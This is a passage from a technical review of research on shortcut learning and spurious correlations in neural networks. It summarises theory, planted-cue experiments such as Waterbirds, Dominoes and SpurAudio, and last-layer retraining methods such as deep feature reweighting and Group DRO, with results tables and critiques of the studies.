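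The Waterbirds experiment is more informative about representations because its encoder, a ResNet-18, was frozen. The researchers trained a linear classifier on random combinations of the encoder's features. The worst-group test error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. All the models used the same encoder, so the larger ones were making poor use of the available information.

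In simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only if the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was sufficiently less noisy than the core feature. Larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced or the spurious feature was replaced by noise. Discarding much of the majority also helped, because a model gains less from a shortcut when fewer training examples fit it. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

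*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on a spurious feature. This implies that relying on the feature can improve in-distribution performance, as in Colored MNIST.

### When the core feature is harder to compute

So far, the network has received the core feature as a ready-made number. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a network that has to construct it. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction p of examples, where p is less than half. The remaining numbers are noise.

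The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot profit from memorising exceptions. If θ is the size of the initial weights and η the step size, a neuron's early growth per step is roughly

shortcut: η × (current shortcut weight + θ)
XOR: at most η × (current XOR weight + θ/√d),

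leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Both weights compound, but the shortcut's head start is larger by a factor of about √d, or 100 for inputs with 10,000 entries.

Once the shortcut produces a typical majority margin of γ, the XOR weight grows more slowly, by a factor of about e^−γ. This is again gradient starvation, but in a network that learns its own features. By the theorem, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows, even after training long enough that the network would have learned XOR had there been no shortcut.

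The theorem requires p to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. For a fixed p, the evidence is simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron. In that calculation, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.94 for a 5% minority. The background in the two-feature example stalls at the same margin before shape catches up. After the shortcut stalls, the XOR weight grows slowly and eventually overtakes it. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, the formula gives an overtaking time nearly five times as long for a 1% minority as for a 10% minority, and about 32 times as long for a 0.1% minority.

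In simulations with larger minorities, some neurons specialised in XOR while others kept the shortcut, so the network's representation contained both features. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that this separation is why deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the head, can work.

### Whether weight decay removes shortcuts

Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this eventually drives a network away from its shortcut. They assume that two kinds of solution fit the training data perfectly, that training reaches the shortcut first, and that the shortcut has the larger norm (here, the sum of squared weights). The predicted delay before the network changes over is proportional to

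(1/(ηλ)) × log(V_shortcut/V_structured),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and the Vs are the norms of the two solutions. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a tenfold difference in norm, this comes to about 23,000 steps, give or take a constant factor. Weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, moderate decay should remove it after a delay, and strong decay should prevent learning altogether.

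The paper's definition assumes that the shortcut has the larger norm, which is the reverse of geometric skew. In the example with private features, the solution that used the shortcut and memorised the exceptions had a norm of 0.97, against 4 for shape alone, so a preference for small weights would favour the shortcut. The paper also contradicts its own definition by giving the shortcut the smaller norm when it explains why training finds the shortcut first.

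The experiments give the theory mixed support at best. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 photographs, with colours that matched the class 95% of the time, and tested the networks on photographs without borders. A small network reached 58–69% accuracy with weak decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay, so moderate decay gave no advantage. A ResNet-18 did peak at moderate decay, as predicted, with 73.9% accuracy under weak decay, 78.1% under moderate decay and 74.7% under strong decay. The theory also predicted that the delay would scale with 1/λ, but it did not.

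On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 10% at every setting. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was highest with the weakest decay (89.1%, against 87.0% with the strongest). The paper attributes these failures to the lack of a "clean" separation between the norms of the two solutions. It introduces this condition to explain its own results, so the theory still needs a test on datasets where researchers have already established the separation.

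Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) improved worst-group error in their large models, though average error rose somewhat. This could happen even if the shortcut doesn't have the larger norm, because a strong enough penalty also makes exceptions harder to memorise, which favours using the core feature.

### From small models to large networks

In all the analyses, a strong, simple feature gains an early lead, but the predictions for later training differ with the assumptions. The two-feature model drops the shortcut if training continues long enough, but the same model with private features never does. The XOR network may learn the core feature and still keep the shortcut.

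These results do not establish what a large network will do with real photographs. The models contain one spurious feature chosen by their designers and start from small weights, whereas engineers often start from an encoder that already represents many features. Nobody can measure the strength of a wing pattern, or the norm of a solution that uses it, before training. If "easier" just means "learned first", the theory is circular, so a useful prediction needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the order in which the network learns features.

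Methods inspired by such theory also have trouble scaling up. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) used how weight matrices change during training to make networks learn more varied features. The method overcame spurious correlations in simple settings, but in a later test on new data, groups of networks trained this way did not appear to beat groups of ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting points. A variant that compared networks by which examples they treat as similar did better on images, but no version of it did better in language modelling.

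Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that the amount a network's features change measures how strongly it has learned them, rather than how good they are. They define quality as the test error of the network's fixed-feature (NTK) counterpart minus the network's own test error. They trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled labels, which contain nothing that could carry over to new data.

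On CIFAR-10, the change in the NTK during training did not distinguish true from shuffled labels, and neither did a measure of how few features the final layer relied on. On an artificial task, the change in the NTK did distinguish them once there were enough data, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference while barely affecting test error. A third measure, of how much of a layer each feature occupies, was somewhat informative in the first layer but unreliable in deeper ones.

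A large change in the representation is therefore not evidence that the network has learned useful features. The study did not test spurious correlations, and its measure of quality is based on in-distribution error. By that measure, a network that learned to detect pasture could score as well as one that learned to recognise cows.

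## Experiments that plant a spurious feature in the training data

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how well each feature predicts the label or how hard it is to detect. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a spurious feature of their choice. They set how often it agrees with the label, train a network in the usual way, and then test it on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on the planted feature.

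How far accuracy falls depends on how researchers break the association between the cue and the class. Like the background-only classifier of cows and camels, a two-class network may rely only on a cue that matches the class 95% of the time. Its accuracy drops to 50% if the researchers shuffle the cue among the test images, and to 0% if they make the cue always indicate the wrong class.

### Dominoes and Waterbirds

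Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each image by stacking two pictures. One class has a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other has a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits are much easier to distinguish than the vehicles. Researchers call images built this way Dominoes.

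Sagawa and colleagues took the birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds from two separate collections of photographs, so its images look more natural. The training set has four groups:

| Group | Training images | Share of that bird type |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%. Waterbirds also make up only 23% of the training set, so a low score for waterbirds on land may partly reflect a shortage of waterbirds in general.

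### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues also built artificial datasets, for which they defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A "linear" feature is negative for one class and positive for the other, so it needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature has five bands that alternate between the classes, so it needs four.

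In one dataset, each input had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and any one of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the features among the test examples and scored how well the network still ranked the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the 5-slab features together. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with a wide fully connected network even when there were 249 complex features.

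Whether a feature counts as simple depends on the other features available. In another dataset, the researchers combined a single 5-slab feature with many 7-slab ones. The networks relied entirely on the 5-slab feature, although networks had ignored 5-slab features when a linear feature was present.

On the stacked images, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 all reached 100% accuracy using the digits alone, and shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect on their scores. The photographs were learnable, since a GoogLeNet trained to tell the cars from the trucks reached 95.4% accuracy.

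In these tests, the ignored features predicted the label no better than the one the networks used. A harder test added noise to the linear feature, limiting it to 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that could each give 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on ordinary test data, and about 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. When trained without the linear feature, the same networks reached 100%.

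Adding a feature therefore lowered in-distribution accuracy by about five percentage points. In Colored MNIST, a network reaches the lowest training loss by relying on the spurious colour, but here a network that used the complex features would have had a lower loss. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that the networks had memorised most of the exceptions. The result held after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, although other training methods might avoid it.

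### What happens to the features a network does not use

Shah and colleagues measured what affects a network's output. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) also trained linear probes on their networks' layers. Their Trifeature dataset has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-50 on subsets with seven classes.

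Many features could be decoded before training. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, colour was perfectly decodable, shape was the next easiest to decode, and texture was the hardest. Training a network to recognise one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. Features irrelevant to the task became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but stayed above chance.

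The researchers then made two features predict the label equally well. The networks strongly favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched the order of decodability before training. In some AlexNet layers, shape was harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Training can therefore weaken a network's representation of a useful feature because an easier one predicts the label equally well.

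A second experiment gave the harder feature an advantage. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires computing an exclusive-or. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples throughout, while the researchers varied the easy feature's rate of agreement from 50% to 100%.

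A small five-layer network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless, but it already preferred the easy feature when that feature was right only 80% of the time. If the two features' errors are independent, this preference is a mistake, because the hard feature is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree. The network was trained on only 256 examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

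The hard feature could be decoded reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and even non-linear decoders recovered little more. The easy feature could be decoded fairly well even when it did not predict the label at all.

An easy feature can also dominate a representation that contains a harder one. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both features, its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann later found (2024) that networks tend to represent simpler features, and features they learn earlier, more strongly than others, even when they have learned all of them equally well.

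### Predictivity and availability

These experiments vary two easily confused properties of a feature: how reliably it indicates the label, and how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

To vary availability and predictiveness separately, the researchers generated a core value and a shortcut value for each example, multiplied each by an adjustable factor, and combined them into an input with 100 entries. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label. The core feature alone gave 90% accuracy, and the shortcut alone gave at most 90%.

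Some use of the shortcut can be statistically justified, so the researchers compared each network with the best possible classifier. Their reliance score is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Shortcut bias is the difference:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

For a shortcut with 85% predictivity, the best classifier in this set-up gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. When the shortcut was much more available than the core feature, networks with non-linear layers gave it too much weight, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased. Trained linear models showed relatively little bias, although a linear model can still favour the larger feature early in training,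 as in the cow and camel example.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer and ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). Such a network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary, which increases with predictivity. For a core feature with 90% predictivity, μ is 1.28, and for a shortcut with 85%, it is 1.04. The shortcut would therefore need only 1.24 times the amplification of the core feature. With 60% predictivity, it would need about five times. The derivation approximates the network and assumes little variation within each class. It predicts which feature the network favours, but not by how much.

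In images, size has a similar effect to amplification. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was more available because it covered more pixels, the network relied on it too much, even when the square was the better predictor. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

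They tested this idea on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird had 99% predictivity and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, the ResNet-18 got better at recognising birds on their usual backgrounds and worse at recognising them on unusual ones. The best classifier would have changed far less. If the background had 95% predictivity and its errors were independent of the bird's, the bird would still indicate the correct label in 84% of the cases where the two disagreed.

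Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on unusual combinations of bird and background. These changes also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet, not only networks trained from scratch.

A shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the true label outside artificial datasets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose when the shortcut became more closely correlated with the true label. On Waterbirds, the measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

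### From a partial correlation to a perfect one

Truong and Truong obtained a simple dose-response curve by adding coloured borders to CIFAR-10 photographs and training a small network at four levels of agreement between border and class. They also tested the network on grey images with only the border to measure how much it relied on the shortcut.

| Border matches class in training | Accuracy without borders | Shortcut reliance |
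|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 10.2% | 1.0 |

With ten classes, a border that matches the class half the time is already a strong cue, yet the network trained with it had the best accuracy in the table. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points between 50% and 80%, by 16.3 points between 80% and 95%, and by 48.3 points between 95% and 100%, where it reached chance. About 2,500 of the 50,000 training images have borders that match the wrong class at 95%, but none do at 100%, so the network can then fit the training set from the borders alone.

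Shortcut reliance was the same at 80% and 95%, but accuracy without borders was much lower at 95%. A network may respond to a border on a blank image and still use the photograph when one is present. Removing the borders also makes the test images look different from the training images, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar non-linear pattern inside networks. They trained networks to recognise one feature and varied how strongly a second feature correlated with it. The second feature was generally no easier to decode than in an untrained network, and often harder. This barely changed as the correlation rose, until the second feature became slightly easier to decode at 90%, the highest level in that experiment.

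### Planted backgrounds in few-shot audio

Most of these networks are small or trained from scratch. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tested larger pretrained models on audio. The researchers mixed target sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, and set the background 8 decibels quieter than the target. The dataset contained 16,378 clips after quality checks.

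The task is few-shot classification, in which a model must recognise new classes from one or five labelled examples of each. In matched tasks, the labelled clips and the test clips of a class have the same backgrounds. In mismatched tasks, the test clips have backgrounds that may also occur with other classes.

The table shows results with five labelled examples per class. The prototype method averages the features of each class's labelled clips and assigns a new clip to the class with the nearest average. Proto-LP also uses how the unlabelled test clips cluster. The first network is small and was trained on SpurAudio, and the other four are large, frozen pretrained encoders.

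| Encoder | Prototypes, matched | Prototypes, mismatched | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 (small) | 71.9% | 61.2% | 56.6% | 54.6% |
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

Pretraining greatly improved accuracy but did not remove the gap, even in Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with seven billion parameters. The frozen encoders could not have learned the planted association, because it existed only in the few labelled clips given to the classifier on top. Their features contained information about the background sounds, and most classifiers used it. The much smaller gaps with Proto-LP show that the same features can support a more robust classifier.

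More labelled examples often made the gap larger. For the small network with prototypes, it was 2.3 points with one example per class and 10.8 with five. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples with the same backgrounds reinforce the association. They also claim that every method has a gap, but three methods on the small network did slightly better on mismatched tasks with only one example per class.

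Their explanation for the gaps is less convincing. Adding a background shortened the feature vectors but hardly changed their direction, so they argue that classifiers that compare only directions should be more robust. But on all four large encoders in the table, their standard direction-only classifier had a slightly larger gap than the version that also uses length. Shorter vectors alone also cannot explain why accuracy differs between matched and mismatched clips, because both contain backgrounds.

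The gap was already present in the first convolutional layer. Four classifiers using features from that layer of the small network lost between 4.9 and 7.7 points on mismatched tasks with five examples. The researchers conclude that the network encodes the spurious correlation from the first layer onwards. But they did not test an untrained layer, which might also pass on the background because it is part of the input. The result therefore shows that early features contain the background, but does not show that training put the association there.

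The paper also finds that the gap grows with "correlation strength", but the quantity it varies is the volume of the background, which is closer to what Hermann and colleagues call availability than to what they call predictivity.

### Limits of planted cues

Planted cues are often cleaner than natural ones. The digit in a stacked image always appears in the same half and never overlaps the photograph, whereas a hospital scanner or a photographer's habits may leave many faint traces, each with exceptions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. SpurAudio's mixtures also leave out room acoustics and differences between recording devices. These experiments show that ordinary training can produce extreme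 reliance on a shortcut, but they cannot show how often this happens on unaltered data.

Like worst-group accuracy, these tests measure the encoder and head together. In the stacked images, the ResNet-50's two class scores barely changed when the researchers shuffled the photographs, but those scores depend on at most two directions in a space of 2,048 features. The representation could still have varied with the photograph along the other 2,046 directions. Hermann and Lampinen's probes suggest that an encoder may either keep or lose information the head doesn't use. The unused features in their images remained partly decodable, but the unused exclusive-or feature was almost impossible to recover.

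## Experiments that retrain only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may have a poor encoder or only a poor head. Fitting a new head to the same frozen encoder helps distinguish these explanations. If the new head classifies these birds well, the encoder already had the necessary information.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this experiment deep feature reweighting. It needs a small held-out set in which someone has labelled the spurious feature as well as the class. On Waterbirds, the procedure is as follows:

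1. Train the whole network on the usual training set with ERM.
2. Discard the head, freeze the encoder and compute φ(x) for every held-out image. Rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Keep all the images in the smallest held-out group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. This gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the bird type from these features, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which sets many weights to exactly zero.
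5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random samples, and average the weights.

The penalty matters because there are 2,048 features and only about 500 images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

The two-feature example of cows and camels, where the background had the larger first gradient, shows why balancing works. In a balanced set, the background matches the label in only half the photographs, so its gradient is 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3) = 0, while the gradient for shape is still 0.25. A head that starts from zero therefore puts all its weight on shape. If φ(x) contained no information about shape, the new head would do no better than chance.

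### Core features behind low scores

Before retraining any last layers, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on four versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
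| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any exceptions got only 38.4% of its worst group right, but 94.0% with the backgrounds removed. It still had its original head, so information about the bird was reaching the output, where the background could outweigh it. On Waterbirds, a network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

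The network in the last row was trained on Waterbirds images without backgrounds, so it could not have learned the correlation from them. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still about the same as that of the network trained at 95% correlation, so a low score alone does not prove that a network learned a shortcut.

Refitting the head gave similar results. In separate runs, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the encoder's training data and used them only to fit the new head. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA's blond-hair task, where gender is the spurious feature.

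These encoders were all pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers also trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on Dominoes images, which show a handwritten 0 or 1 above another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. The top digit was the spurious feature, and the object below it was the core feature. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature accurately for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the network with a new last layer did almost as well on all three as one trained without the spurious half.

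A control experiment complicates the result at 100%. The researchers trained encoders on the top digit alone, then fitted heads to classify the bottom half. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Encoders trained on both halves did about equally well on clothing and vehicles, but clearly better on digits, at about 99%. Features learned for telling 0 from 1 are apparently also useful for telling coats from dresses, so a successful new head does not prove that the encoder learned the core feature because that feature predicted the label. In the 95% and 99% settings, the encoders trained on both halves beat the control on all three datasets.

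LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that deep feature reweighting assumes, without theoretical justification, that networks learn both features. This assumption can fail, as it did for the exclusive-or feature that Hermann and Lampinen could barely recover from their networks.

### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Other methods try to prevent shortcuts by changing how the whole network trains. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the average loss with the loss on the group that is currently doing worst:

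minimise over φ and W: max over groups g of [average loss on g + C/√n_g].

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant chosen by tuning. The second term gives small groups extra priority, because a low training loss on a few examples does not reliably predict the loss on new ones.

Unlike Group DRO, Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need a group label for every training example. It trains one network with ERM, treats the training examples that this network gets wrong as likely members of minority groups, and gives them more weight when training a second network. It uses group labels only on held-out data, to choose its settings.

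Kirichenko and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

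| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Refitting the last layer did better than Just Train Twice on every dataset and about as well as Group DRO on all but MultiNLI. It had the advantage of fitting weights to the held-out data, which the other two methods used only for tuning. It reduced average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. Some loss is expected when the last layer stops using a cue that usually predicts the correct label.

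These scores do not show whether Group DRO also produces a better encoder. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests this by refitting the heads of networks trained with each method. Its version of CivilComments defines the groups more broadly, so its scores on that dataset are not comparable with those above.

| Training and head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
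|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original head | 68.9% | 44.0% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| ERM, new head | 91.1% | 89.4% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO, original head | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| Group DRO, new head | 89.9% | 91.1% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Refitting the heads shrank Group DRO's lead over ERM on CelebA from 46.6 points to 1.7 and put the ERM encoder slightly ahead on Waterbirds and CivilComments, so Group DRO's advantage probably did not come from better features. Refitting barely improved the Group DRO networks, which suggests that their heads were already close to the best available.

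The Group DRO scores in the table come from networks whose training stopped when held-out worst-group accuracy peaked. With longer training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 68.5%, but training a new head brought it back up to 88.2%. Most of the accuracy lost to longer training was therefore due to the head.

### What pretraining contributes

Waterbirds is a weak test of whether one training method produces better features than another, because most of the useful features come from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a head to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, without training the network itself on Waterbirds, and reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. A larger network, ConvNeXt Large, scored 94.0% before Waterbirds training and 94.3% after it. Its pretraining dataset, ImageNet-22k, includes many of the same types of bird. The researchers advise against using Waterbirds as the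 main measure of feature learning.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds without pretraining. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised this to 53.9%, little better than guessing. They attribute the poor result to the small training set.

The evidence for the method is much stronger on CelebA, which has 162,770 training images. A network trained on it from scratch scored 39.8% on the worst group with its original head and 85.0% with a new one. An ImageNet encoder with no CelebA training reached only 73.1%. The network had therefore learned a good deal about hair colour from the correlated data, even though its original head used that information poorly.

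On text, refitting the last layer of BERT-Base, a pretrained language model, gave 37.4% on MultiNLI before training on that dataset and 73.8% afterwards. The same architecture trained on MultiNLI without pretraining reached 45.4%, so good features required both pretraining and training on MultiNLI.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared many architectures and pretraining methods, training 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, worst-group accuracy with a new head rose roughly in line with in-distribution accuracy. This is substantial evidence that accuracy can be a good guide to an encoder's quality, even when the data contain a spurious feature. In-distribution accuracy was a less reliable guide to worst-group accuracy with the original head. Many of the Waterbirds networks scored around 20% on the worst group, whatever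 their average accuracy.

The best networks were trained with ERM and then given a new last layer. A ConvNeXt Large reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, so a stronger pretrained network helped more than replacing ERM with Group DRO. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend.

Weight decay, by contrast, mostly affected the head. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the settings tested, about five points below the best. With new heads, the same network had the highest. Higher worst-group accuracy under stronger weight decay therefore does not by itself show that the encoder has dropped a shortcut.

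### The need for group labels

Building a balanced held-out set, like measuring worst-group accuracy, requires someone to identify and label the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods use group labels at least for tuning, and that anyone who has such labels should also use them to fit the model. Their method needs fewer labels than Group DRO, but when a group is rare, someone may still have to label many images to find enough examples of it. Only 182 of the 19,867 images in CelebA's held-out set show blond men.

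The labels are also more useful on images that the encoder has not been trained on. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% when the researchers fitted the new head to a balanced part of the encoder's training set, and 88.3% when they used held-out images. On Waterbirds, they found that the encoder produced different features for minority images from its training set than for new ones. A head fitted to the training images therefore learns from features unlike those it will receive later.

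A later method, by Qiu and colleagues (2023), does not need a balanced set. It holds out a random part of the training data and refits the head on that part, weighting each example according to its loss.

Some datasets have no examples of one of the groups. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain, which treats the condition, but Izmailov and colleagues knew of no healthy patient with a drain in their data. They refitted the head on all the held-out images without balancing. They measured the probability that the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and took the lower of the results for patients with and without a drain. The lower result rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

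### Skin lesions with missing examples

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the improvement on Waterbirds, where accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 72.86% to 92.55%. They then tried the method on images of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they added patches to 60 malignant images in the held-out set and 479 in the test set.

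| Group | ERM | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |

The paper reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but both figures are for the group that did worst under ERM. After refitting, a different group, benign lesions without a patch, had the lowest accuracy, at 77.72%. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group, and by that definition it rose by 13 points rather than 21.

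It is also unclear how much of this gain came from removing a shortcut. The original network recognised malignant lesions about equally often with and without a patch. If it had treated patches as strong evidence that a lesion was benign, it should have done much worse with a patch, unless the added patches looked too different from the real ones. Malignant lesions made up only 12% of the training set but half of the held-out set, so a new head would probably have identified more of them even without any patches in the data.

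With the new head, accuracy in both classes was higher for images with a patch than for images without one. This may be because the head had learned to tell added patches from original ones, which would itself be a shortcut. The paper does not test this.

Le and colleagues examine which features the new head uses. For skin lesions, refitting set 96% of the head's weights to zero. Activation maps, which show where in an image a feature responds, suggested that some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches or image edges. Some of the features the head kept responded to the lesion. Other features responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and the new head still used some of these.

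The researchers conclude that the new head may still make predictions in a flawed way. They also caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the results may not apply to other datasets.

### Features that respond to both cues

A head can use mixed features without relying on the spurious cue. For example, if one feature equals shape plus background and another equals shape minus background, their sum is twice the shape, and the background cancels out. A direct test of whether the network relies on the cue is to change only the spurious part of an image and measure how much the output changes.

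Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, did this with Dominoes images, using digits as the spurious feature and CIFAR-10 pictures as the core feature. They replaced each half in turn with the corresponding half of another image and added up the absolute changes in the network's outputs. Their score is

average of [core effect / (core effect + spurious effect)] × 100%,

so 100% means that only the core half affects the output.

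| Network | Core effect |
|---|---|
| ERM, digits uninformative in training | 95.6% |
| ERM, digits correlated with the label | 69.9% |
| New head | 81.6% |
| New head plus an extra layer | 83.0% |
| New head and retrained last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Deep attention reweighting | 95.2% |

The new head reduced the influence of the digits but did not remove it. Chew and Wang trace the remaining influence to a standard step in many convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each feature, and the network averages each grid into one number before passing it to the head. Most locations in a grid responded to either the digit or the picture, but not both, and averaging combined the two kinds of response.

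Deep attention reweighting replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module calculates the weights from the activations, so the weights can differ from image to image. The researchers train this module and a new head on balanced data and freeze the rest of the network. The module receives no information about position, so it cannot learn to discard the top half of every image.

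This brought the core effect close to that of a network trained with uninformative digits, which is good evidence that the earlier layers had kept the two cues separable. But Dominoes is a favourable test for the method because its cues never overlap. In Colored MNIST, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so weighting some locations more than others would probably not separate them. Chew and Wang report that their method also outperformed deep feature reweighting on a set of six benchmarks.

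### What a new head can establish

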